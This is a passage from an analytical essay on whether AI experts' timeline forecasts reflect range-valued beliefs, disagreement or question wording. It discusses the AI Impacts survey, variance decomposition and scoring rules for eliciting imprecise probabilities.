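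Households that rounded because they were uncertain didn't have wider inflation forecasts than others who rounded. But Dovern and Glas measured the spread of each household's distribution over inflation rates, which is like the spread of a timeline over years rather than a belief interval. Rounding may also mean something different among experts, since earlier research that Dovern and Glas cite found that professional forecasters who round tend to report less uncertainty.

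### What an unpaid range proves

Nobody in these surveys gained or lost anything by giving a range, so it is hard to know what the ranges meant. About 40% of the German firms said they would choose a range when being particularly cautious. That caution might reflect their beliefs or a reluctance to commit themselves. Similarly, an expert worried about looking foolish could say "10% to 70%" in public, since almost any later estimate would fit, but be happy to bet at 40% in private.

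A single-number answer is weak evidence that a person holds a point credence. More than a third of the people in the dementia study gave a single number at first, then replaced it with a range when the interviewer gave them the chance. If the survey had stopped after its first question, they would have appeared to hold point credences.

Fuster suggested checking whether ranges predict what firms do or plan to do, after controlling for the midpoint. A stricter test would also control for other measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between a firm's best-case and worst-case forecasts. If one AI expert gives a range and another gives only the midpoint of that range, the first should turn down some bets that the second accepts, unless the range doesn't reflect what the first expert believes or that expert always acts on the midpoint.

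It is difficult to design payments so that people earn the most by reporting their probability ranges honestly.

AI forecasting exercises do not appear to have asked experts for a lower and an upper probability of the same event. Forecasters often give a 10% date and a 90% date, as Lifland did, but those are two points on one timeline distribution. A survey could adapt the German question by asking for the probability that a milestone arrives by the end of 2040 and letting experts answer with either a single number or a range. It could also ask half the experts for a single number first and offer them a range afterwards, to see how much the answers depend on the format.

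### When respected colleagues disagree

A range can come from a person's own evidence or from other people. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, note that the same set of probabilities could describe one forecaster's imprecise belief, one forecaster's attempt to respect conflicting sources, or the combined report of several forecasters who each have a precise belief. The German survey avoided some of this ambiguity because the same manager usually answered for a firm each time.

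Disagreement can also turn into ambiguity. Suppose the experts on the split panel, half at 10% and half at 70%, read each other's answers and respect each other's judgment. They might keep their estimates. They might consider both camps equally likely to be right and all move to 40%, becoming the agreed panel. Or they might find no good way to weigh the camps and all adopt the whole range [10%, 70%], becoming the unsure panel. The panel's average would be 40% in every case, and the experts would have learned nothing new about AI beyond their colleagues' opinions.

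The sensible response depends on why the camps disagree. If each camp has seen different evidence, the experts can share it and update their views. If they have all seen the same evidence but weigh it differently, averaging requires a judgment about whose weighting to trust, and some experts may have no basis for making one. They also need to know whether their colleagues reached their views independently, because fifty people who took their 70% from the same well-known forecast don't provide fifty separate reasons to believe it.

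People may also react differently to a disagreement and to a vague consensus, even when both leave them with the same range. If one adviser puts the chance of arrival at 10% and another at 70%, a listener might end up with the same interval as after hearing two advisers who both say "10% to 70%". *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments on this difference. People treated conflicting advice differently from equally informative but imprecise advice when some of the conflicting advisers expressed certainty, and they gave those advisers extra weight. If AI experts behave the same way, a few very confident colleagues could shift their decisions more than the ends of the range would suggest.

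### Are AI probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that forecasters have neither a suitable set of past cases nor an established theory for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They concluded that the published estimates are subjective guesses, which governments shouldn't treat as measurements. A forecast of AI timelines for 2040 faces some of the same difficulties.

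Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, is much more worried about extinction than they are, but in *Science and speculation* (2026) she expresses some sympathy for their position on policy. She compares science with a court, which excludes rumours even though a perfect reasoner could learn something from them. Such standards make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. But the standards also let people with very different starting beliefs agree on some facts, and Cotra fears that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI rules.

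She also thinks this caution could be disastrous for AI, because the technology is changing faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers left the study or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their normal work without AI. Cotra still hopes researchers can build a consensus quickly enough to support serious technical standards, partly because there is now so much AI behaviour to test.

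Neither argument depends on whether experts hold ranges. An expert could have a point credence of 40% and still think a government should act only on evidence that people with other credences would accept. Replacing a guess with a range doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor if the ends of the range are guesses too.

A range can still show which decisions the unreliability affects. Suppose experts can defend only the range [10%, 70%] for arrival by 2040, and a precaution would prevent a loss of 100 units if the milestone arrives by then. Without the precaution, the expected loss is between 10 and 70 units. Whichever probability in the range is right, the precaution is worth taking if it costs 5 units but not if it costs 80. The government needs a more precise forecast only if the cost is between 10 and 70. But if the lower end of the range is 0.01%, the expected loss could be as low as 0.01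 units, so even a precaution that costs 5 might not be worth it.

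## The view that the spread is disagreement and question wording

People who hold the third view think that much of the width in a published AI timeline appears only when researchers combine the answers. Suppose one expert is almost sure that the milestone will arrive around 2035, and another is almost sure it will arrive around 2085. Their average probability that it will have arrived by a given year is about 50% for every year from 2040 to 2080. The average looks like the forecast of one very unsure person, but both experts are confident, and neither needs to hold a range of probabilities for any year.

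Question wording can also widen the combined forecast. If half the respondents read one description of the milestone and half read another, and the two descriptions lead to answers decades apart, the combined forecast will be wide even if everyone has the same beliefs about AI.

Someone with this view can accept that a few experts have interval beliefs and still think that differences between people and between questions are large enough to explain most of the spread. On this view, researchers should measure those differences first.

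### How the AI Impacts survey works

Most of the evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they emailed people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part. They received answers from 2,778 people, about 15% of those with working addresses.

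Each respondent to the question about human-level AI forecast one of two randomly assigned milestones. The milestone was when machines could do every *task* (1,714 people) or every *occupation* (another 774) better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to say when this would be feasible, even if nobody chose to do it.

The questions also came in two forms. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years in which the milestone had each probability of being reached. The other half received three numbers of years and gave the probability for each. Either way, each respondent's answers formed three pairs, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years.

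Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, which gave them a probability for every year. They then averaged the curves year by year. For example, if three people's curves were at 5%, 30% and 70% in 2045, the combined curve would be at 35%. The combined curve reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

Those dates are a historical record of what AI researchers thought in autumn 2023. The forecasts had already changed quickly from the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164. But the 2023 survey is still useful for studying how much an answer depends on the person and the question.

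### What averaging does to the width

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*. He found that the gamma curves sometimes fitted badly, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can't match every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he used curves that passed through all three points.

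Adamczewski's method of combining the curves made more difference. Grace and colleagues had used the mean probability for each year, and he used the median. Suppose three experts are almost sure of 2035, 2060 and 2085. The mean of their probabilities rises in three steps over fifty years, but the median jumps from near 0% to near 100% around 2060. The experts' disagreement widens the mean forecast, but the median mostly leaves it out. For all six milestones that Adamczewski compared, the median gave a more concentrated forecast than the mean.

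| Milestone | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's figures. His mean for all occupations reaches 50% six years before the published date but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, almost 800 years after it passed 20%. His own forecast goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years. The comparison isn't clean, since the last row also mixes the two milestones, but it suggests that much of the width in the published curves came from averaging people who disagreed.

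Even so, among people who gave dates for all tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. So a typical respondent's own uncertainty spanned several decades, before any averaging across respondents.

### How far experts disagree

In Adamczewski's analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and the middle half of experts gave answers from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median was 80%, and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

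Readers could easily have missed this in the survey's published charts, because the shaded band around the combined curve showed how precisely the survey had measured the average forecast. Such a band narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. Adamczewski says a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

Wording accounts for part of the range from 1% to 60%, because the range combines answers to different questions. But people also disagreed when they answered the same question. When respondents gave the chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years, the median was 30%, but about 15% said 4% or less and about 15% said 75% or more.

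People can still understand the same words differently. One respondent may picture robots nursing patients while another thinks only of office work. More concrete milestones leave less room for this, but experts disagree about those too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize, so it is fairly clear what counts as solving one. No AI had solved one when the experts answered.

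Many AI researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree. In an early version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 671 respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do all tasks. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". An expert who learned that respected colleagues had given estimates of 4% and 75% might adopt a range, but most of these respondents probably didn't know their colleagues disagreed that much.

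Some of the disagreement also correlates with respondents' backgrounds. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Ambiguity alone wouldn't explain this, since there is no obvious reason why people from one region should report the earlier end of a range.

### Splitting the variance

A standard result in statistics separates the uncertainty within people from the differences between them. Suppose expert *i* has a distribution over arrival years with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If we average the experts' distributions, then

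variance of the combined forecast = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term is the average spread within people, and the second is the spread between them. If the experts who expect arrival around 2035 and 2085 each have a standard deviation of 3 years, the first term is 3² = 9 and the second is 25² = 625. Disagreement then makes up almost 99% of the total.

This formula works badly on real timeline answers because some people think the milestone will never arrive. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

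We can avoid this problem by choosing one date and considering only whether the milestone arrives by then. If expert *i* gives a probability pᵢ, and the average of these is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p̄. The right side again has a part within people and a part between them.

Adamczewski's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement about whether machines could do all tasks within 20 years. If 30% of respondents said 4%, 40% said 30%, and 30% said 75%, the average would be 36%, close to the actual 35%. The total variance would be 0.230, of which 0.152 is within people and 0.078 is between them, so disagreement accounts for about a third. For all occupations within 50 years, the same method puts disagreement's share at 37%.

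That is a lot of disagreement, but it isn't most of the spread, so the third view is too strong if it means that individual experts are fairly sure. Disagreement's share of the spread should be larger for some later dates. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found big clusters of probabilities near 0% and near 100%. If half of the experts said 0% and half said 100%, disagreement would account for all of the variance.

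Economists also distinguish these two kinds of spread. In a 1987 article, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros studied American forecasters who gave both a best estimate for inflation and probabilities for various rates. The differences between the best estimates tended to understate how unsure the individual forecasters were. For example, every forecaster in a group could estimate inflation at about 3% while thinking that 1% or 5% was quite possible.

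AI researchers seem to disagree more than economic forecasters do. One reason may be that economic forecasters soon find out how wrong they were, which probably keeps their estimates closer together. Nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of when machines will do every task.

Neither part of the variance measures ambiguity, because both are calculated from the single probabilities that people reported, and these are the same for the unsure panel as for the agreed one.

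Ambiguity can also look like disagreement. Suppose all the experts hold the range [10%, 70%] but, when forced to give a single number, each picks one at random from that range. Their answers will average about 40%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The formula will attribute an eighth of the variance to disagreement, even though the experts' beliefs are identical. So widely different survey answers don't rule out the possibility that experts hold ranges.

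### Asking the same thing differently

Wording effects are easier to establish than real disagreement. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups that saw different questions should have had similar beliefs on average, but their median answers were very different.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the latest date offered |
|---|---|---|---|
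| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

For all tasks, people asked for a date put the 50% chance 20 years away. People asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in the fitted curves, which reached 50% after 17 years for one group and 34 for the other.

They had also seen this pattern in 2016 and 2022. In Adamczewski's example of retail sales jobs, about 85% of the people who gave a date for a 50% chance of automation named 2043 or earlier. Among the people who gave a probability of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%.

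Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference, putting the date for a 50% chance 69 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too. The date for occupations should not be later at all, because an occupation consists of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have included physical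 work only when they thought about occupations, or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. In that case the wording had led them to forecast different events, so their forecasts weren't inconsistent.

We can add wording to the variance calculation as a third part. The average chance within 20 years was 35% for respondents asked about all tasks and 12% for those asked about all occupations. If we combine the two groups with equal weight, the difference between those averages contributes only about 7% of the total variance. But that difference could easily change a decision, since a precaution that costs 20 units and prevents a loss of 100 would be worth buying at 35% but not at 12%.

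Most readers see only one of the two results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a forecast for at least one of the milestones; six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, and one gave both. He combined the two milestones partly because he expected people to remember a single headline whatever the survey team did.

### Noise, or a point from a range?

The wording effects might simply be errors. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the date got later, even though a milestone can't become less likely to have happened as time passes. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but other respondents may have made less obvious mistakes.

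Purely random mistakes would roughly cancel out across hundreds of people, so the errors would have to push most people in the same direction. The numbers in a question can do that. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others that asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question, from about one in 20 to about one in 20 million, and were much lower when the question included example odds for unlikely events. The graduates probably hadn't settled on so wide a range after careful thought, but had given theuestion little thought and taken a hint from the examples. AI researchers know more about the subject and are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

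The other explanation is that experts hold ranges and the wording affects which point they report. Suppose an expert holds the range [30%, 50%] for the chance that AI can do all tasks within 20 years. Asked when the chance will reach 50%, the expert could reasonably say "in 20 years", because 50% is in the range. Asked for the chance within 20 years, the same expert could reasonably say "30%". Perhaps people asked for a date imagine how the milestone could be reached, while people asked for a probability imagine what could prevent it.

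If the expert treated the two milestones as the same event, that range would have to widen to run from 2% to 50% to cover the answers about occupations, where the median chance was 2%. Some experts may be that unsure. But a theory that allows such wide ranges can explain almost any pair of answers, so it needs to make a prediction that could be wrong.

One prediction is that wording should matter less for milestones that experts know more about, because their ranges should be narrower. But hints in a question probably also influence people less when they know more, so confirming the prediction wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

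A better test would be to ask the same people both questions, some time apart, and then show them any contradiction. An expert who had made a mistake should want to correct one of the answers, while an expert with a range could stand by both. The AI Impacts data can't be used for this because each respondent saw only one form of question throughout, to avoid confusion.

A third possibility is that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". Adamczewski mentions that purists might prefer this description to saying that experts disagree. An unstable opinion differs from a belief interval. An expert with an unstable opinion might be willing to bet at 30% on Monday and at 50% on Friday, with a definite probability each time, while a belief interval of [30%, 50%] could stay the same all week.

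Researchers can check whether people's answers are stable by asking them the same question again. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, regularly surveys the same AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, of the people who took part both times, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

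The respondents had all seen the same nine months of AI news, so it is surprising that almost as many made large downward revisions as large upward ones. Some may have had unstable opinions, or they may have interpreted the news differently.

A reader who commented on the first 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues is a clearer case. The reader gave their own median dates relative to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then wrote again to say the comparison was inaccurate. The correction came mostly from thinking more carefully, not from news, and the reader admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

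### Timelines in 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 survey also included a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The arrival date is when most of the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

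The Forecasting Research Institute presents 2039 and 2065 as the 25% and 75% points of the AGI forecast itself. The dates describe the forecast's spread over years and don't show how far the experts' own median dates differ. They can look like a measure of disagreement, as if a quarter of the experts expected AGI before 2039 and a quarter expected it after 2065.

The dates also leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Multiplying the chances for each date by 80% gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. These figures are approximate because the median 80% and the median dates may come from different people.

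Wording could matter here too. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Both definitions leave out physical work, which the AI Impacts survey included. So the difference between LEAP's 2050 and the dates from 2023 doesn't show how much anyone changed their mind.

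People who follow AI closely can sometimes explain what they disagree about. For example, some expect the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially as developers use more computing power and better methods, while others don't. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this one disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions" in forecasts based on task length. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters partly to find out where experts disagreed most about the effects of faster AI research.

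A disagreement can be hard to settle even when people know what it is about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast what happened in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The year's results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's timelines.

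In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a "35-65% chance" of AI better than top experts before 2028. This is probably a range across the six authors, though their wording is ambiguous. The group often gives separate forecasts for its members, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did in the spring, and in the November post they call Kokotajlo the most bullish of them.

If the six authors do have point credences between 35% and 65%, they disagree much less than the AI Impacts respondents did. Even if three authors were at 35% and three at 65%, disagreement would account for only 9% of the variance. The rest would come from each author's own uncertainty about whether the AI will arrive in time.

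The same post also shows how different methods can give one group different dates for when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. The group's main computer model gave a median of February 2027 after they adjusted it to match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much AI developers said it increased their productivity gave mid-2028. An author who couldn't decide how to weight these methods might hold a range of probabilities for any given date.

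## What a scoring rule gets from a forecaster who holds a range

AI Impacts paid its respondents for taking part but nothing extra for forecasting well, so they had no financial reason to answer carefully. Economists often address this problem with a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets a forecaster's pay according to the probability they report and what then happens. Under a good rule, a forecaster with a point credence expects to earn the most by reporting it honestly. But a forecaster who has a belief interval and judges by the worst case does best by reporting a single number, which gives no sign of the interval.

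### Paying in chances of a prize

The best-known scoring rule is the quadratic rule, which dates from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts. Suppose an expert reports a probability r that the milestone arrives by 2040. The outcome counts as 1 if the milestone arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't, and the expert receives $100 × (1 − (outcome − r)²). A report of 20% earns $36 if the milestone arrives by 2040 and $96 if it doesn't.

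Experts who dislike risk have a reason to narrow that gap by moving their report towards 50%. For example, an expert with a point credence of 20%, whose utility is the square root of the payment, would do best by reporting about 26%. A researcher couldn't tell that report from an honest 26%.

*Binarised payment* removes this motive by paying in chances of winning one fixed prize. Under the quadratic rule, the chance of winning is

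1 − (outcome − r)²

To run the rule, the researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error, (outcome − r)², is below it. For an expert with a point credence p, the overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. An expert whose probability is 40% has a 76% chance of winning if they report 40%, 75% if they report 50%, and 67% if they report 70%.

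Risk aversion over money no longer matters because the expert can end up with only two amounts. If u₁ is the utility of winning the prize and u₀ the utility of not winning it, expected utility is u₀ plus the chance of winning times (u₁ − u₀). Anyone who prefers having the prize will therefore want the highest chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives a general method for building such rules, which can elicit the probability of an event and other features of a belief.

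The method can fail if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event, as an AI researcher with shares in an AI company would. It also works only if the forecaster has a well-defined probability, as Hossain and Okui acknowledged in an earlier working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009).

### Does binarised payment work?

Hossain and Okui tested the binarised rule on 153 students in Japan. A computer drew a ball from an urn of 100 red, blue and black balls, and the students reported the probability of an event such as drawing a red one. They knew how many balls of each colour the urn held, so the right answer was clear. Each student made one paid report under the binarised rule and one under the ordinary quadratic rule, and an honest report had the same expected earnings under both.

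The mean squared error was 106 under the binarised rule and 170 under the ordinary one, or typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The more risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the ordinary rule, as theory predicts, but risk aversion made no clear difference under the binarised rule.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (*Replication*, 2020) repeated the comparison with 120 people in Australia. They compared people who had seen only one of the rules, since seeing both might have revealed the experiment's purpose. They also kept all the data, whereas Hossain and Okui had dropped some observations, including the least accurate 5%. For probabilities other than 50%, risk-averse people missed by an average of 9 percentage points under the binarised rule and 15 under the ordinary one. Other people did about equally well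 under both.

These experiments show that binarised payment can improve on payment in money, but they don't show that people report honestly under it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested honesty by varying what people knew about the payments. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. They told all the students that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8.

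| What students saw besides that advice | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| no payment details | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| a short description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| the chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| the same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Seeing the actual incentives made people less honest. Only 15% of the students who saw the chances of winning gave the right probability every time, compared with 50% of those who saw no details. The false reports tended to move towards a probability of 50%.

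The payments help explain why. If the red urn has a probability of 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, but it looks like a good trade because the chance falls only to 91% if the urn is red and rises to 51% if it is blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked, and several students said they chose it for this reason. The calculator helped somewhat, so part of the problem was difficulty combining the two chances.

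The distortion can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition. When they gave no payment details, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of winning a tournament. When they gave the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

None of this is a reason to go back to paying in money. Danz and colleagues found that giving participants the payment details also increased false reports under the ordinary quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% for probabilities other than 50%. A survey of AI researchers could leave the details out, but many respondents could work out the payments from even a short description.

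### The report nearest to one half

The students in these experiments had exact probabilities, so ambiguity can't explain why they shifted their reports towards 50%. But for a maxmin forecaster with a belief interval, shifting towards 50% can be the best policy.

Suppose the forecaster's interval is [a, b]. If the event has probability p, a report of r wins with a chance of

1 − r² − p(1 − 2r)

The forecaster doesn't have a single p to put into this formula, so they look for its lowest value over the interval. There are three cases:

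- If r is below 1/2, a higher p lowers the chance of winning, so the worst case is b. The best report would be b itself, but if b is above 1/2 the forecaster should go up to 1/2.
- If r is above 1/2, a lower p lowers the chance of winning, so the worst case is a. The best report would be a, but if a is below 1/2 the forecaster should come down to 1/2.
- If r is exactly 1/2, p drops out of the formula and the chance of winning is 75% whatever happens.

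Putting these together, the forecaster reports the point of [a, b] nearest to one half. Someone with the interval [0.15, 0.55] reports 0.5, and someone with [0.05, 0.30] reports 0.30. The second forecaster's options look like this:

| Report | Chance of winning if p is 5% | Chance of winning if p is 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 17.5% (midpoint) | 94% | 77% | 77% |
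| 30% | 89% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The interval can't be inferred from the report, because a forecaster with a point credence of 30% or the interval [29%, 30%] would give the same answer. A less cautious forecaster would move only part of the way toward 30%. For example, one with the interval [5%, 30%] who gave equal weight to the midpoint and the worst case would report about 24%.

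Asking about the opposite event doesn't reveal the range either. For the probability that the milestone does *not* arrive, the interval [5%, 30%] becomes [70%, 95%], and the forecaster reports 70%. The two reports add up to 100%, as they would if the forecaster held a point credence. When the unsure experts chose separately between each bet and a lottery ticket, they valued the two bets at less than 100% in total, which revealed their range.

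Paying the unsure panel under the quadratic rule would change its average. Its experts, who all hold the interval [10%, 70%], would report 50% instead of 40%, so the panel would look like a group that had settled on even odds. The agreed panel would stay at 40%.

The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid proved a much more general result in 2004. Under broad conditions, a forecaster gets the best worst-case score by reporting the highest-entropy distribution in the set. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, and each scoring rule has its own version of it. For the quadratic rule and a single event, entropy is p(1 − p), the chance of losing that remains even with an honest report. This entropy is highest at one half. Entropy under the other common rule, the logarithmic one, also peaks at one half, so switching rules wouldn't change the report.

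### A timeline built from worst cases

Now suppose a maxmin expert answers questions about three dates, and treats each as a separate task.

| Milestone arrives by | Belief interval | Midpoint | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5–30% | 17.5% | 30% |
| 2032 | 20–60% | 40% | 50% |
| 2040 | 60–95% | 77.5% | 60% |

The reported curve is much flatter than the expert's beliefs would suggest, because the expert reports the highest probability in the interval for 2028 and the lowest in the interval for 2040. The curve rises by 30 percentage points between those years, while the lower ends of the intervals rise by 55 and the upper ends by 65.

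A reader who saw only 30%, 50% and 60% would think the expert had a very wide timeline distribution, with a median of 2032 and a 40% chance of arrival after 2040 or never. Someone with exactly those point credences would have given the same answers. The expert's range of probabilities for each year now looks like a spread over arrival years.

The rule can also hide disagreement. Three experts with the intervals [5%, 55%], [30%, 70%] and [45%, 95%] would all report 50%, so there would be no variance in their survey answers, even though the midpoints of their intervals range from 30% to 70%.

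The flat curve depends on the expert taking the dates one at a time. Suppose the three probabilities rise and fall together, because they all depend on whether current training methods keep working. Then the probability for 2028 can't be at the top of its interval while the one for 2040 is at the bottom. If the researcher pays for one randomly chosen date, and the expert treats the three answers as a single gamble, the best reports are about 19%, 43% and 80%. These are close to the midpoints, but the researcher still can't tell from them how wide the intervals are.

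### Could a rule pay for the range itself?

The obvious remedy is to let experts report a range and score that instead, but it is hard to decide how much to reward them for it.

An expert who knows nothing about the milestone might honestly report "0% to 100%". A natural standard for a scoring rule is that an honest report should do at least as well as any other at every probability the expert considers possible. If the probability is 100%, a report of "100%" is sure to win the prize under the quadratic rule, so "0% to 100%" must also be sure to win if the milestone arrives. By the same argument at 0%, it must be sure to win if the milestone doesn't arrive.

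But then any expert can guarantee a win by claiming to know nothing and reporting "0% to 100%", while an expert with a point credence of 40% who reports it honestly has only a 76% chance of winning. If the researcher discourages this by paying less for "0% to 100%", honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy for an expert who really does know nothing.

Singh and colleagues prove that changing the formula can't solve the problem. Any rule that meets the standard must pay the same for every report, which gives nobody a reason to be honest. They also summarise three earlier results about the same difficulty:

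- Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that a rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let some ranges do worse than more precise forecasts.
- Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that such compromises can reward false precision.
- Schoenfield showed in 2017 that any rule whose scores change smoothly with the report either becomes trivial or fails to match forecasts to the facts in some natural decisions.

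Researchers may still be able to discover a forecaster's range despite these results. The standard is demanding because it compares reports separately at every probability, without accounting for how the forecaster weighs a gain at one against a loss at another. A researcher who knows how the forecaster makes those trade-offs has more information for inferring the range.

### Drawing the weights at random

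Singh and colleagues propose paying the expert a fixed fee plus a share of whatever benefit the forecast's user gets from acting on it. Suppose the user is a government, which tells the expert in advance how it will combine the probabilities in the expert's range. If the expert judges reports by the same method, lying can't improve the payment, because the government already chooses the best action for the range it receives.

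However, lying may not reduce the payment either. If the government always acts on the midpoint, the reports "10% to 70%", "30% to 50%" and "40%" all lead to the same action and the same payment. Singh and colleagues show that the problem arises for any fixed method that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every probability in the range.

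Their solution is for the government to choose the method at random *after* receiving the report. The expert knows only how likely each method is. In a simple version, the government draws a weight w between 0 and 1, acts on the probability

(1 − w) × lower end + w × upper end

and pays the expert by the quadratic rule for that number. An expert with the interval [10%, 70%] who reported "40%" would lose nothing if w were 1/2. But if w were 0, the expert's own interval would give 10% and the report would give 40%, which costs 9 percentage points of winning chance. The same loss occurs if w is 1. If every weight is equally likely, the average loss is 3 points, and only the honest range avoids any loss.

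Singh and colleagues need several assumptions for this result. Every way of weighting the range must have some chance of being drawn, and each probability must have its own best action. The second assumption fails when a government only decides whether to buy a precaution, since a 10% and a 40% chance of arrival might both lead it not to buy. An expert could then change the report without affecting the decision or the payment.

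The most doubtful assumption is that the expert adopts the government's weights. The expert must evaluate the payment as if the milestone had a 10% probability when the government draws w = 0 and a 70% probability when it draws w = 1. But the draw is random and contains no information about AI, so the expert has no obvious reason to change probabilities because of it.

A maxmin expert who kept judging every report by its worst case in [10%, 70%] would not report that range. If the expert reports different lower and upper ends, the scored number varies with w, and the quadratic rule penalises that variation. The expert would do best by reporting "50%", as before. The method therefore works for experts who are willing to let someone else decide how to weigh their probabilities, but not for those who already have their own way of weighing them.

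### If the forecaster is known to use the worst case

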